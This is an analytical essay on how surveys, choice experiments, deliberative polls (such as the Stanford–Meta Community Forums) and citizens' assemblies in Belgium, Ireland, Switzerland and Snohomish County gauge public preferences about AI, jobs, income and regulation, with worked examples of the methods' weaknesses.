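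A choice between two options can be unfair even when both have a stated cost. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 6,594 Americans chose between two priorities. One was helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. The other was encouraging American companies to innovate and outcompete the world, even if they profit while eliminating jobs in the United States. Respondents preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%, but the stated cost of that option fell on companies, while the other option threatened jobs like the respondents' own.

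### Separating the features

When people choose guardrails over a ban, researchers can't tell which part of the package they liked. Choice experiments, also called conjoint experiments, address this by randomly varying each feature of a proposal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one on AI regulation, in which proposals vary in purpose (safety or technological innovation), who is responsible (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international). Each respondent compares three pairs of proposals for the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare.

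A smaller example with invented numbers shows how researchers estimate the effect of one feature. If proposals differ only in purpose and level, four are possible. The table shows how often people choose each proposal over a randomly drawn rival.

| | Purpose: innovation | Purpose: safety |
|---|---|---|
| National rules | 40% | 64% |
| International rules | 36% | 60% |

Safety proposals win (64 + 60) / 2 = 62% of the time and innovation proposals win (40 + 36) / 2 = 38%, so switching the purpose from innovation to safety raises a proposal's chances by 24 percentage points. The same calculation for level gives 52% for national rules and 48% for international ones, so switching from national to international rules lowers a proposal's chances by 4 points. Because the features are combined at random, safety proposals have international rules as often as innovation proposals do, and the level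 of the rules can't explain the 24 points. People in this example slightly dislike international rules but would generally accept them to get safety.

These effects are averages, and they can mislead readers about what a majority wants. Suppose 40% of people always choose safety. The other 60% prefer innovation but care more about the level of the rules, so they decide by purpose only when both proposals have the same level, which happens half the time. When two proposals differ in purpose, this 60% will choose the safety proposal a quarter of the time because it has the level they like. Safety then wins 40% + (60% × ¼) = 55% of these contests, although 60% of people would choose innovation if everything else were equal. The experiment gives extra weight to people who care intensely about a feature. That may be desirable, but it means the result can differ from that of a majority vote.

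### Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income

The trade-off between work and income would affect daily life more than most others. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, people from many countries answer questions online and respond to one another's statements. The project recruits them through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and uses an index to track how well they represent the world. For the eighth dialogue, it worked with the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the gains from AI, and questioned 1,041 people in 64 countries.

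Participants chose between two societies in which AI does most tasks. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 52% preferred a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" and 39% a "Guaranteed Income Society", in which work is no longer central. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the remaining 9% had no preference. The jobs society led in every region with a substantial sample, though only by 47% to 41% in North America.

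Participants were choosing between a basic income and jobs with shorter hours and better conditions than today's. Only 27% said their current job met their own definition of a good one. A choice experiment could vary the hours and conditions separately, and might show that some of the 52% wanted the better conditions more than the guarantee of work.

Participants' reasons suggest that many valued work for itself. Those who chose jobs talked about identity, purpose and social connection, and some feared that idleness would lead to crime or drug use. Those who chose income wanted to do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher whom Perrigo interviewed, offered another explanation, that people trust work to get them ahead more than they trust an AI economy to pay them a stable income. If so, some participants didn't believe the income would be guaranteed.

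In polls, Americans also favour jobs over income support. When Blue Rose Research asked what the government should prioritise for people who lose work to AI, 54% chose creating good jobs and 17% direct income support. In another of its surveys, 12,000 Americans imagined a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work, and they too preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income (Ramamurti, *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*). The preference for jobs looks reliable, but its size varies a great deal with the question.

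### Services at home, cash from a fund

Two other answers from the eighth dialogue seem to contradict each other. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automates many jobs, 57% of participants chose free public services, such as healthcare, education, transport and housing, and 10% chose direct cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

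The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. There is some support for this in the same survey, where 27% of respondents trusted their government to do what is right and 56% distrusted it. Corruption was also the most common concern about an AI wealth fund, named by 49%.

Distrust of government is unlikely to explain the whole change. Cash rose from 10% to 67%, so at least 57% of participants must have chosen it for the fund but not for their community. Only 56% distrust their government, so practically all of them would have had to switch if distrust were the only cause. The 17% who neither trust nor distrust their government may have had doubts too, but even if they are included, nearly four in five would have had to switch. Distrust should also have made public services less attractive in the community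 question, because governments run or pay for most of them.

The wording of the options may also explain the difference. In the community question, public services were free and came with appealing examples. In the fund question, they shared an option with government grants, so a participant who wanted clinics but didn't want to send money to ministers had no good way to say so. Distrust may have mattered partly because the wording tied services to governments.

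The two questions also concern different recipients. People may have pictured their own neighbours in one case and the world's poorest in the other, and 64% wanted a fund to serve the poorest regions first, even where AI had not caused the poverty. Someone could consistently want a better hospital at home and cash for a family abroad that can't afford food. International funding for services can also have public support. CNRS News' *Citizens of the world on the same wavelength* describes research in which the median respondent in five Western countries wanted to give low-income countries 30% of a global tax on millionaires, for education and health programmes. But respondents were choosing how to divide the money between countries, not whether to hand it out as cash.

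Wording and the change of recipient probably account for much of the reversal, and distrust adds to it. The project publishes its data, so anyone can check how the 27% who trust their government answered. If about two-thirds of them also chose cash for the fund, distrust would explain very little. A new survey could go further by offering half the participants "better public services" without the grants, and by adding an option for services from an independent body. Until then, neither the 57% nor the 67% reliably shows whether people prefer services or cash.

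### Revealing preferences or creating them

A sceptic could call many of these preferences non-attitudes, or answers made up on the spot, because few people have ever ranked AGI coordination against national control. When Sargent and colleagues let people reject every option, more people rejected them all than chose any single overseer. In the AI Policy Institute's paired choices, 12% to 22% of respondents were unsure.

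But a preference formed while answering isn't necessarily arbitrary. A person who has never considered a guaranteed income may know what losing a job was like and can apply that experience to the question. The recurring lead for jobs is easier to explain by such experience than by an accident of wording. People have less experience to draw on when answering about AGI coordination, and those answers changed more with how it was described.

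Forced choices can also hide what people want most. Of the participants in the eighth dialogue who could not decide between the two societies, 72% agreed with a statement that work gives purpose while guaranteed income gives freedom, and that balancing the two is hard. A reader of Ramamurti's essay similarly argued that one person may need both at different times of life. Asking people to choose between two options is most useful when a decision-maker actually faces those two options, as voters do in a referendum. Otherwise, whoever writes the options has ruled out compromises in advance.

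Varying the size of a cost would help show whether people are weighing it. Pollsters could tell different groups that a safety review would delay new medicines by one month, one year or ten years. If support stayed at 65% across all three delays, respondents would probably be reacting to the word "safety".

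## Deliberative polls and considered opinion

An ordinary poll describes what people think now, and few people have a reason to study AGI coordination or guaranteed incomes before a pollster asks about them. A deliberative poll asks a random sample about an issue, gives them a reason and some help to study it, and then asks them again. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the method, argues that when the sample learns about the issue and discusses it under good conditions, its final answers show what the whole public would think if everyone could do the same.

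Fishkin directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has held several deliberative polls on AI since 2023, most of them with Meta. In the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, he says that the first of these polls "revealed the public's considered judgments" about what people should be able to use AI for. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the poll recorded what 1,545 people thought after a weekend of deliberation.

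### How the method works

The 2023 forum took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and its subject was how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. YouGov gave a first questionnaire to 16,344 members of its online panels and asked whether they would join a weekend of discussion. People opt in to these panels, so YouGov approximates a random sample by weighting the answers.
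2. The organisers divided the 5,476 people who were interested into a group that they invited and a control group that they didn't.
3. The invited group received a briefing on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had vetted it.
4. Participants discussed the proposals by video in groups of about ten. Software moderated the groups by running a queue for speaking, prompting quiet members and stepping in when someone was uncivil.
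5. Each group wrote questions for panels of experts with competing views.
6. Participants answered the questionnaire again. So did 1,108 members of the control group, who had seen no briefing and joined no discussion.

Each person fills in the second questionnaire alone, and the groups don't have to agree. The poll produces a set of individual opinions rather than a joint recommendation.

### Subtracting the control group's change

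People may change their answers because of recent news, or because the first questionnaire made them think. These influences affect the control group too, so researchers subtract its change from the participants' change. One 2023 proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to offer the best experience, even without telling them. Scores run from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

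| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 |
| American control group | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.37 |
| Brazilian participants | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 |
| Brazilian control group | 5.75 | 5.85 | +0.09 |

The estimated effect of the forum is −0.97 − (−0.37) = −0.60 in the United States and −1.06 − 0.09 = −1.15 in Brazil. Participants in the two countries changed their scores by similar amounts, but the effect looks almost twice as large in Brazil because the American control group had also turned against the proposal.

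The subtraction assumes that without the forum, participants' views would have changed as the control group's did. This matters most for the largest German result, a net rise of 1.01 in support for the idea that chatbots should draw their information mainly from the user's national organisations. Participants' support rose by only about 0.48, and the rest comes from an unexplained fall of 0.53 in the control group. The two German groups also differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum, when chance would produce about two such differences, so their views might have changed differently even without the forum.

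### What moved in 2023

The table gives net changes for the proposals that moved most or that divided the countries. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations without informing the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| use them if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
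| be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| help with a relationship without the other person knowing | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| give international organisations' views even against local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | +0.49* | −0.25 |
| draw mainly on the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |

The results in the first two rows are the most convincing, because independent samples in four countries moved in the same direction. By the end, between 78% and 88% of participants in each country supported using past conversations if people knew about it and could delete them. Without those conditions, support ranged from 25% in Germany to 38% in Spain.

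On other questions, deliberation moved opinion in different directions in different countries, so what an informed public would think seems to depend on the country. The share of Spaniards who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54%, while the German share fell from 42% to 40%. Brazilians became less willing to let international organisations override local views, and Spaniards became more willing.

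Most opinions barely changed. Of the 144 net changes (36 proposals in four countries), only 30 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that stays the same is also a considered judgement, because people still hold it after hearing the counterarguments. But on the proposals where opinion stayed the same, an ordinary poll of the same people would have given almost the same answer for much less money.

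Percentages can make the changes look larger than they were. The share of Americans who wanted to stop entertainment chatbots from answering questions outside their role rose by 15.6 points, one of the biggest increases in the forum. About two-thirds of that rise matches a 10.6-point fall in "don't know" answers, which suggests that the forum helped many people form an opinion rather than change one. That is still useful. The average score also rose in the control group, and the net change of 0.28 wasn't statistically significant.

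### Agents, glasses and a state law

In October 2024 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a second Community Forum, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed nineteen proposals. The Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls. They also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region to standardised ones, and favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues.

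*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Lab, adds that people wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers rather than have memory switched on by default. They became less likely to think proactive agents are intrusive. Agreement that AI will make people feel less lonely fell, although it had risen by 11 points in Spain and 8 in Germany the year before.

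Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the next forum, on AI agents, held in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent needed approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents, as the 2024 participants had, but wanted the agent to ask about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language. The Lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

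At a separate Meta forum that month, 319 Americans gave their views on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that support for recording only when the wearer directs it rose from 73% to 86%. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%, the largest rise in support for any proposal about the glasses. These figures compare answers before and after the forum without subtracting the control group's change, so the forum's own effect may have been smaller or larger.

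Forums have covered legislation as well as products. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the design. With only 52 people, the Colorado sample would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

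### What the averages hide

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. After a discussion, they might rate it 3, 5 and 7, staying in the same order but moving slightly closer together. Or they might rate it 8, 5 and 2, with the strongest supporter and the strongest opponent switching sides. The average stays at 5 either way.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of reshuffling opinion mixing and measures it with Kendall's tau. Each pair of participants scores +1 if the person who was more supportive before the forum is still more supportive afterwards, and −1 if the two have swapped places. Tau is the average score, so it equals 1 if nobody swaps and 0 if half the pairs do.

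On 41 of 44 questions in the 2023 forum, tau was lower for participants than for the control group, which had only answered a questionnaire twice. The median was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, which means that roughly 34% of pairs swapped places among participants and 31% in the control group. Meta's 2022 forum on the metaverse, which had over 6,000 participants in 32 countries, showed the same pattern, with figures of about 38% and 35%.

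Goyal and colleagues read the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their positions rather than just drifting together. That is plausible, though confusion would also reshuffle people. The control group's movement may be more striking. Nearly a third of its pairs swapped places without any briefing or discussion, as we'd expect if many first answers were non-attitudes. Deliberation raised that share by about three percentage points.

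Averages also don't show whether opinions moved closer together. Discussion brought them closer on some questions but not on others. Among participants, opinions became more spread out on 39% of questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, while in the control groups they almost always became slightly less spread out.

### From the participants to the public

Fishkin's inference from what participants thought to what the public would think needs several premises:

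1. The participants began with roughly the same opinions as the public.
2. The forum gave them the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side.
3. Their final opinions resulted from those facts and arguments.
4. The rest of the public would have responded to the same conditions in the same way.

Therefore, the public would hold the participants' final opinions if it were informed.

The control group can't confirm premise 1, because its members had also said they wanted to take part. A better check would compare participants' first answers with those of the nearly 11,000 people YouGov questioned who weren't interested in taking part.

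Premise 2 depends partly on how much people learned. Participants' knowledge rose in 2023, but often from a low level. By the end, half of the American participants knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to present something false as fact), up from a third. Only 24% correctly identified the kind of data used to train language models. At the forum on AI glasses, the share who could define "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who correctly answered the question about training data rose only from 12% to 13%. People may not need to know about training data to decide whether a chatbot should tell them it keeps their conversations, but they would need much more technical knowledge to judge whether a company can control a superhuman system.

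#### Control of the briefing and agenda

Whoever writes the briefing could tilt the result. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, participants became more positive about AI's effect on their lives, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. A critic might find this suspicious, since companies that sell AI would presumably welcome the shift.

A slanted briefing may explain the shift, but some people may also have liked the chatbots they tried. The share of American participants who had used one rose from 60% to 71% during the 2023 forum. Participants also moved toward some views that are less convenient for a technology company. More Americans agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data (57% before, 69% after), and opposition to the hidden use of past conversations grew in every country.

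The organisers' main safeguard is to have outsiders check the materials. In 2025 the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. When participants in the forum on AI glasses judged the process, over 90% agreed that everyone had the opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Organisers could directly test whether it matters who writes the briefing by giving half the groups one written by the companies' critics. If both halves ended up with the same opinions, authorship would be much less of a concern.

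Vetting does less to fix gaps in the agenda, because even a balanced briefing can't make up for a missing proposal. All three versions of the proposal on past conversations promised "the best user experience", so nobody rated the practice without that benefit. The forum's central question was what principles chatbots should follow when they engage with people, which presupposes that companies will offer chatbots.

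#### Group pressure

Premise 3 fails if people change their minds to fit in. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related danger, group polarisation, in which like-minded people who talk to each other become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. But Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation, about half of which found an increase in polarisation and half a decrease.

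Deliberative polls assign people to groups at random, which is usually said to prevent like-minded groups, but this works less well when the public already leans strongly one way. If 80% of people support a proposal and the rest oppose it, about 97% of random groups of ten will have a majority in favour. Support for control by the wearer of AI glasses began at 73% and grew, which could be due to good arguments or to group polarisation.

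Hidden use of past conversations is a better test, because opinion moved against its initial lean. Among Americans, support fell from 44% before the forum to 34% afterwards, while opposition rose from 36% to 52%. Opinion reversed similarly in Spain. Group polarisation would have increased support, so something else must have outweighed it, probably the arguments about privacy.

Transcripts offer some evidence about what persuades people. Goyal and colleagues studied a 2021 event in which 617 participants from 38 American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms. The researchers used a language model to rate 6,232 statements. A group's average voiced support for a proposal, rated from 0 to 2, strongly predicted how its members' opinions changed. Each extra point of support was associated with a rise of 1.6 points on the 10-point opinion scale. Among members who said nothing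 about the proposal, the rise was still 1.2 points.

The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, whereas new ideas made no detectable difference. This suggests that reasons matter and that the link is not just conformity, but the model counted examples and anecdotes as justification, and a moving anecdote can persuade people without being typical. The event also had no control group, and people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing may have voiced that change in the discussion.

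The association is also large. If one group's statements averaged 1.5 for support and another's averaged 1.0, the first group would be expected to shift by 0.8 points more, which is larger than the forum's net effect on American views of past conversations. The group a participant happens to join can evidently matter as much as the forum itself. These differences largely cancel out when many groups are averaged, but a forum with only a few groups could give a different answer if the organisers ran it again.

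Premise 4 is hard to test directly because the rest of the public never takes part in the deliberation weekend. The closest substitute is to repeat the deliberation with new samples. The results on past conversations were consistent across samples, since Brazilians, Spaniards and Americans deliberated separately and all moved significantly in the same direction. The results on humanlike chatbots were not consistent in this way, so it would be safer to claim only that they show what informed Spaniards would think.

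#### Fading

Participants answer the second questionnaire after the last expert panel, when the arguments are fresh. Their opinions may change back once they return to their usual news and friends. The published results of the AI forums don't show how long the changes lasted. Researchers could question both groups again, as they did a year after a 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy in the United States.

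A defender can answer that the inference still holds, because forgetting the facts later doesn't change whether people would support a policy with those facts in mind. This reply is sound, but it makes the result less useful for a company whose customers will judge its product in their ordinary state of mind, years after the forum.

Considered judgements about AI can also go out of date even if participants remember their deliberations. Before deliberating in 2023, half of the American participants thought AI had a positive effect on their lives. A new American sample in 2025 began at 38% and reached only 47% after deliberating. Two years of experience with AI, or of news about it, seem to have affected opinion more than a weekend of discussion, although the samples and question wording differed.

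### Narrow questions

The forums mostly produced considered preferences about how a product should work. The questions covered which sources a chatbot should use, whether it should discuss offensive topics and what an agent should remember. Companies have to make these decisions, which is an advantage over asking people to imagine a perfect world. But someone could answer every question without mentioning whether they want to keep working, who should own the most powerful systems or what they hope their children's lives will be like.

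The forum on AI glasses came closest to asking about a future. Participants judged the same proposals again for a world ten years from now in which many people wear the glasses, but nobody asked whether they would like to live in that world. Their answers hardly changed. For the future scenario, 83% wanted to control what the glasses record, compared with 86% for the present. Some expected the technology to run itself more reliably by then.

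The method can handle larger questions. The college participants in 2021 debated a wealth tax and a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult. A deliberative poll could also cover the choice between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income, with a briefing on what each would cost and how a government might pay for it. Participants could explain their reasons to one another before choosing, and researchers could see whether jobs kept their lead. Participants would still be rating futures that the organisers had described, because the questionnaire has to offer the same options before and after deliberation.

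## Citizens' assemblies and joint recommendations

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, the members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals and adopt a joint text, so they can propose things the organisers didn't think of. But most members have to support the text, and it doesn't show what any of them would have written alone.

According to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, public bodies have used such assemblies more than 600 times, on subjects from abortion to urban planning. Some are called citizens' juries or citizens' panels. At least four assemblies since 2024 have dealt with AI.

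| Place | Dates | Members | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | February to April 2024 | 60 | How AI should develop in Europe | 9 key messages |
| Ireland | September to December 2024 | 24 | Whether to use more AI in health care | 25 recommendations |
| French-speaking Switzerland | November 2025 | 40 | What role AI should play in society | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County, Washington State | May and June 2026 | 40 or 29, depending on the source | How the county government should use AI | 35 recommendations |

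### From remit to vote

The details vary, but an assembly usually goes through six stages:

1. Remit: the sponsor sets the question that the members will answer.
2. Lottery: organisers invite people at random and draw the members from those who say yes, usually with quotas.
3. Learning: members hear experts and question them.
4. Deliberation: small groups compare hopes and worries, and the assembly settles on a few themes.
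5. Drafting: groups turn each theme into proposals, and the other members comment on them.
6. Vote: the assembly adopts the proposals that win enough support.

Members of a citizens' assembly talk about the life they want and the one they fear mainly during deliberation. The assembly's remit, the drafting and the vote all limit how much of this reaches the recommendations.

An assembly's remit can exclude what some members want before they have had a chance to say it. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) quotes a member, Jessica Rhodes, who cared most about AI's effect on the environment and complained that facilitators kept steering the group back to the official subject. The organisers replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers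 eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Other members had arrived hoping that the county would use no AI, but then read a list of the AI tools it already had.

Drafting narrows members' wishes in a different way, because someone must be able to carry out each recommendation. A ministry cannot act on "I want my children to grow up among people rather than screens", so members have to find a measure it could take, and that measure may capture only a small part of what they wanted.

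### The Swiss assembly

The French-speaking Swiss assembly documented unusually well how its pool of potential participants narrowed. EPFL, a federal university of technology in Lausanne, held it over two weekends with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 random addresses. They received 734 answers, and 177 respondents offered to attend all four days. The organisers chose 40 of these volunteers by weighted lottery.

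On the first day an EPFL professor, Marcel Salathé, explained how AI works and what resources it needs, and members talked with two national politicians. On the second day they heard more experts, then wrote down the issues that mattered to them and voted on these, which left eight clusters. On the third day they reduced the eight clusters to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Five groups then each wrote objectives for one cluster.

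The participants spent the last day on proposals, some for society at large and some for policymakers. The full assembly debated the drafts, voted between rival ones where necessary, and edited the wording live on a large screen. EPFL counts 20 proposals, but the published text contains 19, because the fifth issue has one proposal for society instead of two.

Three of the proposals for policymakers show what happened to the members' wishes along the way.

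| Issue | Objective | Final proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to AI and healthy use of it | Promote social, cultural, sporting and artistic gatherings, to avoid an "all-AI" world | More funding for activities such as sports clubs, scouts and theatre |
| Preparing the world of work | Guarantee dignity and support for people whose jobs AI removes or changes | "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI" |
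| Telling human work from AI output | Label human creation | Federal recognition and support for a label that proves a person made something |

The assembly came closest to describing a whole future with the phrase "all-AI world", and the members clearly didn't want such a world. In the end they asked for money for clubs and theatres. A minister could act on that, but it doesn't limit AI, and someone who read only the proposal might not guess that AI had prompted it.

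The tax responds much more directly to its objective, which was to support people who lose work, though the wording doesn't say that they would get the money. A finance ministry would also have to work out whether "providers" are the companies that sell AI or the employers that install it, and how to prove that AI caused a job loss.

The members decided to label human work rather than AI output. This is surprising because 90% of survey respondents wanted AI systems to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and labelling AI output would have been the obvious next step. The members may have reasoned that artists have good reason to label their own work, while people who pass off AI output as human work would not label it. The drawback is that artists then have to do the labelling.

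EPFL published no vote totals, so a proposal that everyone liked looks the same as one that barely got through.

Some of the members' broadest wishes appear only in the preamble, which the organisers based on members' remarks at the end of the assembly. Members wanted everyone to remain free to choose whether to use AI, and they wanted AI systems to have less power to make decisions on their own. None of the 19 proposals would directly secure either. The preamble is a better guide to the future the members hoped for, but a government is likely to work from the proposals.

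### The members' priorities and the survey's

The questionnaire asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. EPFL reports that 68% of respondents chose data protection, but gives the other results as shares of all answers. The table converts those into approximate shares of respondents.

| Priority | Chosen by | In the assembly's text |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 68% | Part of the fifth issue; one proposal, on education, mentions it |
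| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 41% | Proposals for a law, an audit body and the label |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 40% | A request in the preamble |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 17% | An issue of its own, with four proposals |
| The economy | 12% | Funding for AI research and development |
| Equal access | 10% | Part of the second issue, whose proposals mostly concern education |

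The number of proposals can't show which issue the assembly's members thought most urgent, because the format gave every issue about four. This makes it hard to tell whether members cared far more about work than the survey's respondents did, and far less about dangerous AI, as the results seem to suggest. The survey's limit of two choices also lowered its figure for work, since 59% of respondents said in a separate question that they were very or extremely worried about job losses. Human contact wasn't on the survey's list of priorities, so nobody could choose it.

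Deliberation may have changed what the 40 members cared about, or they may have differed from the other 694 respondents from the start. EPFL could check this, because all 40 had filled in the questionnaire before the assembly. If they ranked work as low then as the other respondents did, the four days of the assembly would probably explain its rise.

One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL hosted the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main lecturer, so members may have been repeating what they had heard. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The survey is better evidence that the proposal reflected more than the lectures, because 57% of people who had heard no lecture trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members may well have made the same request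 elsewhere, but a different host would have removed the doubt.

### Snohomish County, Ireland and Belgium

The Snohomish assembly came about after reporters found that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. The county council backed the assembly to advise on the county's own AI rules. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports 40 members on the first weekend, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. KNKX counted 29, as did Sanford (2026) in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*. The difference may be due to members dropping out.

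Members received $500 each for three weekends. They heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from the county employees whose work they were writing rules for. They also acted out scenes, including one in which an AI phone operator did not recognize that a caller was reporting a heart attack. On the last day they voted anonymously on more than 50 proposals, and 35 reached the required 80%. Sanford lists several of these: people should always make the final decisions, staff should disclose when they use AI to answer an email, and residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks. The members also wanted a permanent "human oversight board" of experts, residents and county employees.

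The Irish jury had a narrower subject and more time. IPPOSI, an organisation that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, recruited 24 people from 371 applicants. Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*, describes six online sessions with expert witnesses and a weekend of drafting in person. Ryan (2025), in *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare*, reports that the jurors supported early use of low-risk tools under human supervision. They asked for a regulator that could impose penalties and a separate commissioner to handle patients' complaints. They also accepted that developers could train AI on people's health data by default, provided that people are clearly informed and can opt out. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, the jurors also requested backup plans in case AI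 systems fail.

The Belgian government held its citizen panel on AI during its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, stresses that members wrote a vision of what is and isn't desirable rather than a list of recommendations. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), by the Belgian Presidency, explains that the organisers began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications and avoided a formal definition of AI, so that members could choose their own themes.

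The Belgian results also show how far a joint text can differ from members' private opinions. Members' average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5 out of 5 over the three weekends, yet the first message they adopted warns of unemployment, lost pay and a threat to many professions. They may have come to see these as risks that good policy would prevent, but someone who read only the message would probably think members were worried.

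All four groups wanted people to stay in charge of AI, and all wanted the public to know more about when or how it is used. They differed most over whether AI should replace workers. The Irish jurors said that AI in health care should never replace people, and the Belgians said much the same about work in general. The Swiss assumed that some jobs would be lost and asked for a tax and retraining. In Snohomish, a proposal that the county should not use AI to replace "an entire department or position class" failed with 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 people, and one more vote would have passed it. Rhodes told KNKX that the county couldn't reasonably pay for an AI system and also keep every employee whose work it did. The Belgians didn't have these expenses to consider, which may have made their principle easier to adopt.

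### What AI is for and what it must not do

The table separates goals from safeguards because a list of recommendations can contain many rules for AI without indicating what anyone wants from it. A goal is something AI should do for people. A safeguard prevents AI from doing harm or protects people from its effects. The last column contains everything else, such as research funding, staff training or a national strategy.

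| | Texts counted | Goals | Safeguards | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | All 19 published proposals | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Snohomish County | 10 of 35 recommendations | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Ireland | 11 of 25 recommendations | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Belgium | All 9 key messages | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Two of the Belgian messages contain both a goal and a safeguard. The Irish and Snohomish rows cover only recommendations described in news reports and summaries, and journalists may find a new regulator more interesting than a plan to improve patient care. Three of the Snohomish items come from Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with the help of AI. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Four of the eight Swiss proposals in the last column concern education and social life, and someone could reasonably call them safeguards, although none of them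 names a use for AI.

People had hopes for AI, even though the recommendations lack goals. In the Swiss survey, 53% were very or extremely enthusiastic about spending less time on repetitive tasks, and 49% about better health care and diagnosis. Medicine was the most consistent hope across the surveys. The Swiss group's proposals, made shortly after the survey, include neither of these hopes.

The most likely reason is that the groups had different tasks. Three of them were advising governments, which can regulate a technology more easily than they can ensure that it leads to a cure for a disease. The Irish jury's subject was already a use of AI, so jurors had less need to name one. The Belgians had to say how they wanted AI to develop, and they responded with goals, such as relieving teachers of paperwork so that they could spend more time with students, speeding up research on nuclear fusion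 and disease, and helping farms and builders waste less. They also said that people should get some of the time AI saves, so that they could better balance work with the rest of life. The groups differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Organizers could test this explanation by giving two halves of one assembly different tasks.

The Belgians saw that if AI does more of the work, governments will collect less from wages to pay for social security. They suggested taxing profits from AI and called a universal basic income a "valid avenue", but admitted that their view was not fully developed and proposed a separate panel on the economy.

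### Does consensus make the text bland?

Critics often complain that joint drafting produces sentences nobody could object to. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, observed the Belgian panel and found its visions abstract. They argue that emphasizing consensus leaves members little room to dissent or to criticize how power is distributed. Snohomish's 80% rule shows how this could happen. Six of 29 members could block a proposal, and the simplest way to win their support was to remove whatever they disliked.

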